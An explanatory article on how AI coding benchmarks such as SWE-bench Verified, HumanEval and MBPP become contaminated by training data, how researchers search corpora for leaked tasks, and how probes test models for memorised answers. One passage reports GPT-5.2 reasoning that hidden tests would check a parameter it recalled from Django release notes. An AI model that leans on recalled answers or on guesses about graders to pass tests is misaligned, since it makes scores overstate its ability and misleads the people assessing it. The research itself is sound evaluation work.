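# Keeping AI coding benchmarks uncontaminated by training data: private codebases, their limits, and how leakage is detected

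## How coding benchmarks work and how their answers reach training data

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, graded automatically, that researchers and companies use to compare AI models that write software. Most of the tasks come from public sources, especially open-source projects, and AI developers train their models on the same sources. A model may therefore have been trained on a task or its solution before being tested on it. Contamination means that a model's training data contains a benchmark's tasks or answers, or close variants of them. It can inflate the model's score. Leakage is a broader term for any way an answer reaches a model, including during the test itself, such as through a web search.

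Coding benchmark scores inform both safety assessments and purchasing decisions. OpenAI uses them in its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to finish software tasks unaided was a key component of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* added that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. An inflated score can lead a buyer to give a model work it cannot do. In a safety assessment, it makes a model look more autonomous than it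 is. This errs on the side of caution for a single release, but it makes forecasts based on the trend in scores unreliable.

### What a SWE-bench task contains

Early coding benchmarks such as HumanEval set short, self-contained exercises that a few lines of code could solve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced these with repairs to real software, taken from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep and discuss their code. A project's files and their recorded history form a repository. Users open an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature. A contributor answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the maintainers merge it into the project if they approve. Each merged pull request that settles an issue therefore supplies a question and a worked answer.

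Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the software behaves correctly. Then they ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

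In each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it stood before the fix, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. It does not see the gold patch, the human-written code change used as the reference solution (33 lines on average), or the hidden tests used to grade its submission. Some of these tests fail on the old code and must pass after the change. Others already passed and must still pass, to show that the change broke nothing else. A submission that passes all the tests is accepted even if it looks nothing like the gold patch.

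OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which announced that the company would no longer report results on the benchmark, reprints a short example from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, the login function `authenticate()` queries the database even when it has no username to look up. The gold patch adds two lines that make the function return immediately if the username or password is missing.

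Models now attempt these tasks as agents, working in steps with tools supplied by software called a harness (or scaffold). In the runs that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes, the model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the output and chooses the next action. The usual measure is the resolve rate, or pass@1, which is the share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt. The harness has a large effect on this rate. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a custom harness raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. A gap of a few points between two models therefore means little unless both ran under the same conditions.

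Many of the original tasks were unfair because some issues were too vague to act on and some tests rejected correct repairs. In 2024 OpenAI paid for a clean-up in which 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to discard it. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the original team chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes a later benchmark that also draws on private company code.

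The screening did not address contamination, and OpenAI warned in the same announcement that the tasks were probably already in the training data of models trained on internet text. Brand and Denain's breakdown of the 500 tasks adds to the concern. Nearly half come from Django alone, over 80% come from five projects, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They considered it safe to assume that all current and future models are likely trained on this code, its later changes and even the issues.

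### The routes into training data

The most obvious route into training data is the source code itself. For years the standard training sets held one snapshot of each repository, usually the latest. *The Stack v2*, documented in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), draws its code from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that crawls public repositories. A merged fix stays in the project, so any later copy of Django contains the two new lines of `authenticate()` unless someone has rewritten them. The snapshot doesn't mark those lines as the answer to an issue, but a model that has memorized the newer file has most of the information it needs when the benchmark task is to repair the old one.

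Newer training sets include a repository's version history as well as its latest copy, so they can contain the same fix many times. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) followed 2,229 SWE-bench gold patches through later versions of the files they changed, counting each version that kept at least 90% of the patch's substantive added lines word for word. The median fix appeared in 18 later versions on the project's main line and 24 across all branches. Developers routinely deduplicate their data by grouping near-identical files and keeping one from each group, but the file they keep may well contain the fix, and usually will if they keep the newest. Chopra did not trace the fixes through a deduplicator or measure any effect on scores. The repetition matters because models memorise a passage more readily the more often it recurs, although the studies that found this looked at exact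 repeats, and nobody has yet shown the same for near-copies of a file.

Pull requests expose answers more directly, because they pair the fix with its issue. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA prepares models for agent work by training them on 12.1 million merged pull requests, with linked issues and review discussions where these exist. In each training example, the model sees the state of the repository and has to reconstruct the change that the contributor submitted. This is very nearly a SWE-bench task with the gold patch as the target. The practice is common. GLM-5's developers, for example, reported 160 billion tokens (word fragments) of such data, from roughly 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests.

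NVIDIA's team removed the SWE-bench repositories and their forks, the public copies that other users make, from its repository data. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) also excluded repositories that overlap with the benchmark. Excluding whole projects is a much stronger safeguard than excluding single tasks, but a blocklist misses any copy that isn't on it. Chopra points to mirrors and to projects that include a copy of another project's code. How many other developers do this much is unclear because, as Singhal and colleagues remark, technical reports rarely explain how developers build and filter such data.

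A blocklist of repositories also misses what people write about the code elsewhere. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had perhaps been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI traced this to knowledge of Django's release notes. A blog post or forum answer could have contained the same information.

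People also copy the benchmark itself. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for every HumanEval prompt and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates. The researchers also suggest that benchmark questions may leak when outsiders test a model through the developer's online service and the developer then samples that usage to make new training data. They did not observe this directly, and a developer's own logs would be the place to look for evidence.

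Copies that keep the original wording are easy to filter out. Most filters look for matching strings of text, so they can miss copied code and flag unrelated code. Renaming a variable breaks the match without changing what the program does, while changing a single word can turn one task into another, as in Matton and colleagues' example of "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb". A filter loose enough to catch every paraphrase would also delete a lot of uncontaminated code.

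Synthetic data, which developers make by having one model write exercises and solutions for another, can bring many paraphrased benchmark problems into training data. Matton and colleagues trained a Cohere model further on *evol-instruct*, a widely used set of 110,000 synthetic coding prompts with answers. Its HumanEval score rose by 9%, but its score on 161 new problems commissioned for the test did not change. The synthetic set may contain disguised HumanEval problems, and the researchers did find many prompts with equivalent meaning. Another possible explanation is that the stock of short interview-style exercises is limited and a set that large may simply cover most of it. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

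Benchmark text can also enter a synthetic data pipeline in small ways. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) had a model invent changes to randomly chosen functions and write them up as pull requests. Each time, they showed it a real pull request from SWE-bench Verified as an example of the format. They state that no information about the benchmark's bugs or issues reached their training data, but this is true only if the model copied the example's format and none of its content.

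The most recent route is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its code passes the tests. This requires many runnable tasks, which developers mine from GitHub much as Jimenez and colleagues did. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports applying the method to Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which then scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified. *daVinci-Env* (2026) assembles 45,300 tasks from 12,800 repositories and filters out SWE-bench Verified's own tasks. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trains only on repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench. Filtering by task is the weaker precaution because it can leave in other issues from the same projects, and training on those teaches the model the same code.

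Choosing a model by its benchmark score inflates that score, even if nothing from the benchmark enters the training data. A developer with several candidate versions of a model may release the one that scores best, and some of that score will be due to luck or a narrow fit to the benchmark. Matton and colleagues liken this to p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives the wanted answer.

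### Exposure and memorisation

Depending on the route, a model may have been trained on the repository, the task, or the answer, and the advantage differs in each case.

Jimenez and colleagues thought in 2023 that familiarity with a repository would not help a model cheat. Most of the models they tested did about as well on issues from 2023 onward as on older ones. But those models solved fewer than one task in twenty, even when the researchers gave them the right files to edit, so any advantage from familiarity would have been hard to detect.

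Later experiments found that training a model on a project's code can raise its score on that project's tasks. Shen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 synthetic work sessions in Django's code, without using the benchmark's issues or gold patches. It solved 52.2% of the 231 Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, matching the much larger model that had generated the sessions. Training on general coding data did not achieve that score, even with twice as many examples. However, the researchers took their copies of Django from five dates spread across the period that the benchmark covers, so the later copies would already contain the fixes for earlier tasks. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports a cleaner test, which used a copy of the mathematics library SymPy from just before the first of the test issues. Extra training on that copy raised the score on later SymPy issues from 33.3%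 to 42.4%. The test had only 22 issues, so the model solved about two more than before.

Under the definition above, knowing a repository well is not contamination, because neither the task nor the answer is in the training data. But it still affects how a score should be interpreted. A benchmark that takes nearly half its tasks from Django favors models that know Django, so a company whose code no model has seen should not expect the same performance.

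A model exposed to a task in training has seen the issue and often the discussion around it, which can settle details that the tests check. One task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, requires a warning message with exact wording. OpenAI explains that the developers decided on that wording only while discussing the pull request. An agent working from the issue alone has almost no chance of guessing it.

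Exposure to an answer in the training data does not necessarily lead a model to memorise it. Memorisation is the ability to reproduce specific training text, as opposed to working the answer out. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* how much exposure and memorisation can differ. They fine-tuned a model on 5,061 recorded attempts at 230 SWE-bench Verified tasks, giving correct repairs the most weight, and then applied reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They tested the model on those 230 tasks, 180 other tasks from the same projects, and 90 tasks from projects left out of training.

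| Tasks | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 used in training | 33.9% | 37.4% | 45.7% |
| 180 others, same projects | 33.3% | 36.7% | 44.4% |
| 90 from other projects | 28.9% | 32.2% | 40.0% |

The model gained 11.8 points on the first row and 11.1 on each of the others, a difference of less than one task in the group of 90. If it had memorised the repairs, its gain on the first row would have been much larger than the rest. The result covers only one training recipe, and Mohsin and colleagues caution that the model's original training may have included all of these public repositories. Still, it is good evidence that having a task in the training data can do little for the score on that task in particular.

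A model can also benefit from exposure without being able to recite anything. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so many correct fixes fail because they don't include it. A model that has partly memorized the later code might supply the name and pass, even if it can't reproduce a full line of the gold patch. OpenAI reports evidence that, for this reason, models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed.

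### How much contamination adds to a score

Suppose that a share c of the tasks is contaminated, and that a model solves clean tasks at rate p and contaminated ones at rate q. Its score is then

score = (1 − c)p + cq

Without contamination the score would have been p. Subtracting p leaves the inflation:

inflation = c(q − p)

If c = 0.2, p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, then on a benchmark of 500 tasks the model solves 200 of the 400 clean tasks and 90 of the 100 contaminated ones. Its score is 290 out of 500, or 58%, compared with the 50% it would have scored without contamination. A contaminated benchmark can still give a fair score, because the inflation is the product c(q − p). If exposure does not help, q equals p and the inflation is zero for any c.

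Unequal exposure to a benchmark can change how models rank, whereas equal inflation would leave the ranking intact. Suppose a better model than the one above solves 55% of clean tasks, has seen only 5% of the benchmark in training, and also solves 90% of the tasks it has seen. It scores 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 56.75%, which is below the weaker model's 58%. The order flips whenever the weaker model's extra inflation (here 8 − 1.75 = 6.25 points) exceeds the better model's lead on clean tasks (here 5 points).

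Contamination may have distorted model rankings on HumanEval. When Matton and colleagues ran 28 models on their 161 new problems, Mistral Large dropped from first place to fifth, and Claude 3 Haiku from eighth to fourteenth. But the new problems were deliberately harder, and models can differ in how well they handle difficulty, so contamination is only one possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* observed that a company may also have a strategic reason to abandon a contaminated benchmark, since contamination can make its rivals look better.

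The formula assumes that the contaminated tasks are no easier than the clean ones. They may be older or simpler, in which case part of the gap between q and p reflects difficulty and the formula overstates the inflation. The larger problem is that c can't be determined from a published score. If q is 0.9, a score of 58% could come from a model that had none of the benchmark in its training data and solves 58% of clean tasks, or from one that had 40% of the benchmark in its training data and solves 37% of the rest.

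## Searching training corpora for benchmark tasks

Anyone with a model's training data can search it for a benchmark's tasks and measure directly how much of the benchmark is contaminated. Few developers publish that data, so most searches have used three open collections. The Pile is a general text collection that includes a large sample of GitHub code. The Stack is a collection of GitHub source code that the open project BigCode assembled and used to train its StarCoder models. The third is the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Estimates of contamination vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things as a match.

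### How matching works

The simplest method compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, give an example that defeats it. One function is the reference solution to a task in MBPP, a set of 974 short Python exercises, and tests whether all the numbers in a list are different. The other comes from The Stack. In shortened form they read:

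```python
def test_distinct(data):
    return len(data) == len(set(data))

def is_simple(graph):
    return len(graph) == len(set(graph))
```

The two functions do the same thing but use different names. Without punctuation, each has nine words and therefore seven 3-grams. They share no 3-grams because every run of three words includes a name that differs.

Near-duplicate hashing uses short n-grams and allows partial overlap. It relies on the Jaccard similarity J, the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number of distinct n-grams across both. The two functions above have eight 2-grams each and share two ("return len" and "len set"), so J = 2/14, or about 0.14, which is below the typical duplicate threshold of 0.7 or higher.

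Calculating J for every task and every file would take too long, so researchers use a shortcut called MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing. A hash function gives each n-gram an arbitrary number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text. Two texts get the same smallest number with probability J. If the program repeats this with 100 hash functions and cuts the resulting list of 100 numbers into 20 bands of five, it need only compare texts that agree on at least one whole band. The probability of that is

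P = 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

P is 97.5% when J = 0.7 but about 0.1% when J = 0.14, so the renamed function would almost never come up for comparison. A verbatim copy can also be missed if it is in a long file. If a function has 50 distinct 2-grams and the file containing it has 1,000, J is only 0.05.

Syntax-tree comparison is designed to match code even when its variables have been renamed. A parser turns each program into a tree of operations that ignores variable names, and the software compares pieces of the trees. Riddell and colleagues used Dolos, a tool for catching plagiarism in programming courses. Dolos gave the full versions of the two functions a similarity of 93 out of 100, against 79 for a character-by-character comparison. But it gave another copied MBPP solution a score of 0 because someone had commented out most of the code, and parsers ignore comments. It also falsely matched an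 MBPP function that counts numbers greater than or equal to zero with one that counts values less than or equal to zero, giving the pair a score of 100.

Embedding search can find the same task in a different form. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used this method to match an MBPP exercise on flattening nested lists with a training text that solves it by a different algorithm. Texts that only share a topic can also have similar embeddings, so someone still has to check the matches. In their data, 60–85% of the closest matches were real duplicates.

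### What the searches found

Riddell and colleagues searched The Pile and the Python part of The Stack for the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP. They slid a window the length of each solution across the code and kept the 500 closest passages. They ran Dolos, which compares syntax trees, only on those passages because running it on everything would have taken an estimated 520,000 processor hours for MBPP alone. They counted a task as seen if either the text or the syntax tree matched perfectly. By that standard, The Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval and 3.6% of MBPP, and The Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP.

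They could also check whether the seen tasks were simply easier. StarCoderBase, trained on The Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP tasks that the search found there and 33.8% of the other 396. CodeGen-NL, trained on The Pile, had seen almost none of those 104 solutions. It found those tasks harder than the rest, solving 11.5% of them compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain StarCoderBase's advantage. In the earlier formula, c is 0.208 and q − p is 37.4 points, so StarCoderBase's score of 41.6% is inflated by 7.8 points. The same check would not work on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions in The Pile are also in The Stack.

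The largest search, *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), covers 83 software-engineering benchmarks in Python, Java and C/C++. It compared them with StarCoder's training files, about 1.7 trillion pairs in all, using MinHash on 2-grams with a threshold of 0.7. Eight experienced programmers then reviewed the roughly 6,700 flagged pairs, with two people checking each pair, and confirmed 1,950 as duplicates. Average leakage was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++.

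Leakage varied widely between benchmarks. QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with one faulty line each, had leaked completely because the training data included a copy of its repository. It accounts for more than half of the Python average. The rate for SWE-bench Verified was 10.6%, or 53 of its 500 tasks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to GitHub issues in the training data. That figure counts copies of the issue, the old code or the fix without distinguishing between them, so it doesn't estimate how many gold patches StarCoder saw. The training data may contain many more patches than the method found, since it is poor at finding a short patch inside a long file.

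Zhou and colleagues also compared scores on APPS, a collection of problems from programming websites. A StarCoder model with 7 billion parameters solved 4.4% of the leaked problems and 0.9% of the others, a ratio of 4.9. But they list only 108 leaked problems, so 4.4% amounts to fewer than five solutions. They had no second model to show whether the leaked problems were easier, and problems that many people copy to GitHub may well be. (The 108 are also about 1% of the benchmark's 10,000 problems, not the 10.8% that the paper prints.)

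Estimates for MBPP show how much depends on the method:

| Search | Training data | What counts as a match | Share of MBPP found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | StarCoder's Python files | Near-duplicate text, confirmed by reviewers | 0.4% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Pile, GitHub part | Perfect match of text or syntax tree | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Stack, Python part | Perfect match of text or syntax tree | 20.8% |
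| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3's data, partly sampled | Same task or key insight, according to an AI judge | 100% |

The first and third rows describe nearly the same data. The gap between their figures is probably mostly because Zhou and colleagues compared tasks with whole files, but some of the syntax-tree matches counted in the higher figure are also false. A different detection tool produced the 65.4% figure in *MHPP* (2024). *MHPP* suggests that the crowd workers who wrote MBPP could take questions straight from websites.

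Spiesberger and colleagues searched for semantic duplicates, their term for training texts that set the same task as a benchmark item, set a more general one, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, about 260 GB of text. For each task, they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each dataset and had a Gemini model judge whether they were duplicates. Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of their problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

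The MBPP result is convincing, since the closest match was a duplicate for 90% of the tasks. However, it reflects MBPP's choice of tasks as much as contamination, because flattening a list is a textbook exercise that any large collection of code will contain. The Codeforces figure is less certain, because only 28% of those problems had a duplicate as their closest match, and the share of problems with a duplicate rose as the judge examined more candidates. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they checked a limited number of candidates and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a test against human labels. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should reduce these errors. Even so, if errors were independent, a 1% error rate would produce at least one false duplicate among 100 unrelated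 candidates for 63% of problems.

### What training on duplicates does

To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on copies or rewritten versions of half of a benchmark's tasks and tested it on both halves. For MBPP, they used HumanEval as a control to see whether the gains carried over to a related benchmark.

| Extra training data | MBPP tasks with duplicates | Other MBPP tasks | HumanEval |
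|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on exact copies raised scores mainly on the copied tasks, as expected from memorisation. Training on rewritten versions raised scores on both halves of MBPP about equally, and on HumanEval by nearly 12 points. Each figure has a standard error of between three and four points, so the gain on the other MBPP tasks could be chance, though the HumanEval gain probably isn't. The code results don't fit the "shallow generalization" in the paper's title, which means improvement on one benchmark that does not carry over to related ones. The model seems to have become better at short Python exercises in general. Some of that improvement may come from learning from a stronger model, since Claude Opus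 4.5 wrote the worked answers in the training examples.

The pattern in the title appears more clearly in MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries. Training on duplicates of half of the stories raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy on the control benchmark didn't change, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it. A further test used four rewritten duplicates of each story per 10,000 training examples, the paper's estimate of how often MBPP duplicates occur naturally. Scores on the half without duplicates ended 10 to 11 points above those of models trained without any duplicates. Because 125 stories were duplicated at once, the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, a large share for a single benchmark.

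This complicates any comparison between contaminated and clean tasks from the same benchmark. If training on some tasks also raises the score on the rest, the difference q − p will be small even when the whole score is inflated. Mohsin and colleagues found equally flat gains on SWE-bench Verified, which is evidence against memorised repairs, but their model may still have learned habits that help mainly on that benchmark.

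### Whether copyleft licences keep code out

Some benchmark designers try to avoid contamination by choosing code that AI developers have a legal reason not to train on. A copyleft licence such as the GPL requires derived software to be released on the same terms, and a company that trains on GPL code may fear that this applies to its model or to its customers' programs. The public part of SWE-bench Pro relies on this argument. So does *The Heap* (2025), a test set of code under such licences, but it also excludes everything that matched The Stack and other common training sets.

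Copyleft code gets into public training sets. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, surveyed 53 models trained on whole code files and compared the available training sets with a collection of strong-copyleft code. Of 514 million files, 38 million (7.4%) were exact duplicates of files in that collection. Every training set contained some, including those whose creators had selected repositories by licence. However, an exact duplicate does not show which copy came first. Some of these files may have been released under a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, before someone added them to a GPL project.

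Copyleft files can get past the licence filter used for The Stack v2. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that the dataset excludes copyleft code but keeps both permissively licensed files and files with no licence. GitHub records listed a licence for only about 3% of repositories. For the rest, software looked for licence files and applied each licence to the files stored alongside it. If someone copies a GPL file into another project without its licence, the filter labels the file as unlicensed, or as permissive if the project has a permissive licence, and keeps it in both cases. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training set that uses an earlier version of The Stack, acknowledges the same weakness for projects that bundle other people's libraries.

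In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured how often files from projects with restrictive licences appear in The Stack v2 without a restrictive label. They used World of Code, an index of nearly all public repositories and their histories, to find the project where each file first appeared. Of the dataset's 583 million files, about 2.9 million (0.5%) came from such projects, of which 1.9 million had no recorded licence and 1.0 million were labelled permissive. The smaller version that BigCode prepared for training still had about 286,000 of these files. Tracing files to their origin is a better method than counting duplicates, but it finds only unchanged copies of whole files, so it misses copied functions and edited files.

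The licence filter therefore makes deliberate inclusion less likely but does not guarantee that any particular file is absent. Popular projects, which benchmarks tend to use, are probably the least protected because people copy them most. The filter also helps only if a developer applies it, and Katzy and colleagues list OpenAI's Codex among the models trained on non-permissively licensed files.

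*AgentSeal*, a forum post by the makers of an audit tool of that name, provides direct but weak evidence on all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The tool found text from 12 tasks in its own index of training data. It also found gold patch text from 234 tasks (32%) in repositories other than the original, and hidden test code from 148 tasks in the public pull requests. The post reports that 76 source repositories are probably in The Stack v2, but this must be an error because the public tasks come from only 11 repositories. The figure may refer to tasks.

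The makers warn that the 234 matches do not prove exposure before any model's training cutoff, because they had no dates for the copies. The copies include forks, mirrors and possibly test repositories that others built from the benchmark after its release. The audit does show that many answers are easy to find in public despite the licences, as expected for merged fixes in open-source projects.

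### Decontamination filters and canary strings

Developers can remove benchmark tasks from their data before training, a step called decontamination. GPT-3's filter looked for matching runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for matching strings of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied these and several newer filters to the duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's data. No filter removed more than 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and together they removed 10.9% and 0.6%. This was a hard test because Olmo's developers had already filtered the data, presumably removing the easiest matches. It shows that text filters miss rewritten tasks, but it doesn't measure how well they remove plain copies.

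Filters also miss exact copies. BigCode removed text matching HumanEval and MBPP from The Stack, but Riddell and colleagues still found perfect matches there, some of which a text filter should have caught. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers reported scores. The developers have since corrected this. Zhou and colleagues suggest also checking repository names, which would have excluded the copy of QuixBugs. They also suggest dropping repositories with "leetcode" in their names, after the site of interview problems that many benchmarks draw on. This would remove rewritten solutions too, along with a good deal of legitimate code.

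A canary string is a unique random marker that a benchmark's creators put in every file to make copies easier to recognise. They ask developers to discard any document that contains it. Developers can find these documents with a single exact search, which requires no threshold and produces almost no false matches. But developers aren't required to run the search, and it misses any copy that has lost the marker. Someone who pastes one HumanEval problem into a blog post probably won't include the marker.

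BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks published in 2022, includes a canary string. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) nevertheless states that parts of BIG-bench accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its reported results. If a model can complete a canary string, the string must have been in its training data, but it could have come from a page that discusses the string and contains none of the tasks.

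A canary does very little to protect benchmarks built from real repositories. It can mark the files in which SWE-bench stores its issues and gold patches, but the patches for Django are also in Django's own source code, where the maintainers have no reason to add a benchmark's marker.

### Closed training data

The leading laboratories do not publish their training data, so none of these searches covers the models whose scores attract the most attention. StarCoder dates from 2023, and the Olmo 3 model in these experiments has only 7 billion parameters. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that their results do not show Olmo to be unusually contaminated, as they could examine it only because its developers published the training data.

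Public collections can partly stand in for the closed ones. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* covers 224 million GitHub repositories and keeps near-duplicate files in its full version. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* gives the dataset's cutoff as 7 August 2025, so a researcher could search it for the answers to fairly recent benchmarks. A match would show that a developer could easily have collected the answer, but not that a particular developer did. A model could also be contaminated without a match, because laboratories also use licensed and synthetic data that no public crawl contains.

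Even when the training data is open and contains the answer, the model may not benefit. One MBPP task is to compute the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on down to zero. StarCoderBase's training data contained ten or more programs similar to the reference solution, but the model wrote a function that adds up every whole number below n. Riddell and colleagues think the hard part was understanding the question, and copies of the code without the question would not have helped with that.

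## Asking models to reproduce the answers

Outsiders can test a model for leakage even when its developer keeps the training data closed. They give the model a fragment of a benchmark task and check whether it reproduces details that the fragment did not contain, such as a file name, a line of code or the wording of a comment. A model that supplies such details has either memorised them or worked them out from general knowledge, and it is hard to tell which.

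### Naming the file from the issue text

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and the text of an issue, without any of the code, and asked which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it matched a file that the gold patch edits. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks, and the lowest-scoring model did so for 60%.

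These figures are high for projects that contain about 760 Python files on average, but they don't prove that the models memorised the answers. Someone who had worked on Django for years could find the right file for many Django issues without having seen them before. If you know how Django arranges its folders, a complaint about username validators leads to `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`. In 27% of the tasks, the issue text itself reveals the location. The 76% therefore means little until we know how well the same models do on tasks they are unlikely to have memorised.

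Liang and colleagues assembled several comparison groups. One consists of SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified subset. Another consists of newer issues from the same projects, most of them later than the original benchmark. A third comes from seven popular projects that SWE-bench does not use, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The code of these seven projects is very likely in the training data too.

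| Tasks | Number | All ten models | o3 | o3, issues that don't give the file away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample) | 200 | 57–71% | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 43–59% | 59% | 50% |
| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | 245 | 46–56% | 55% | 47% |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the best result on outside projects, slightly below the values in its own chart.)

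o3 scored 21 points lower on the last row than on the first. General skill at navigating well-known Python projects doesn't explain this gap, because it should help about equally on both. Familiarity with SWE-bench's particular projects can't explain most of the gap either, because o3 still scores 17 points lower on new issues from those same projects. A plausible explanation is that o3 memorized the tasks or their fixes.

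Factors other than memorisation could also explain the 21-point gap. Human reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear issues, which make the file easier to guess. Newer issues may concern files that did not exist when o3's training data was collected. Project size and layout may also matter. Nearly half of Verified comes from Django, which has a very regular layout, while the outside group includes PyTorch, which is enormous. The paper gives no file counts for that group. The 21 points are therefore probably an upper limit on the effect of memorisation rather than an estimate of it. Accuracy was even lower on a C# benchmark and a set of refactoring tasks, but these are poor comparisons because the first is in another language and the second describes each task in about 15 tokens, against 451 for Verified.

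A second probe tested whether models had memorized the code. Liang and colleagues deleted from each file the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the model to write them again, given the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token runs in the answer that also appear in the fixed function. Claude Opus 4 reached 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on outside projects. The measure also depends heavily on a model's coding style. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 3.6% on Verified, although it had named the right file for 68% of the tasks.

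The old version of each function was also public, so a model might have memorised that instead. The researchers therefore compared each answer with both versions. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were a few points closer to the fixed code. On newer issues, six of the eight models gave answers closer to the old, faulty code. This contrast is the more persuasive result, because a model that had worked out the fix from the issue should give answers closer to the fixed version in both groups. However, the differences are small and the measure is noisy.

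The third probe left out the issue and showed the model only the lines above the place where the gold patch makes a change. The model had to continue the file. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, compared with 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11.7% for o3-mini. A changed block can be a single predictable line, and the researchers report no comparison group for this probe, so we can't tell how many of these matches a model could have produced without having seen the fix.

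### OpenAI's automated interrogation

OpenAI used a more persistent method in its audit of 23 February 2026. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it had GPT-5 question three models: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. It could change the target model's instructions, the question, or the opening words of the target's reply, depending on what had worked so far.

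After each turn, a judge model recorded how much new task-specific information the reply contained and graded the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answer, its questions could reveal it. A second judge checked every case graded "strong" for such leaks, and OpenAI's staff read the cases they published. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports a slower variant, in which human experts reveal the issue piece by piece and judge the replies themselves.

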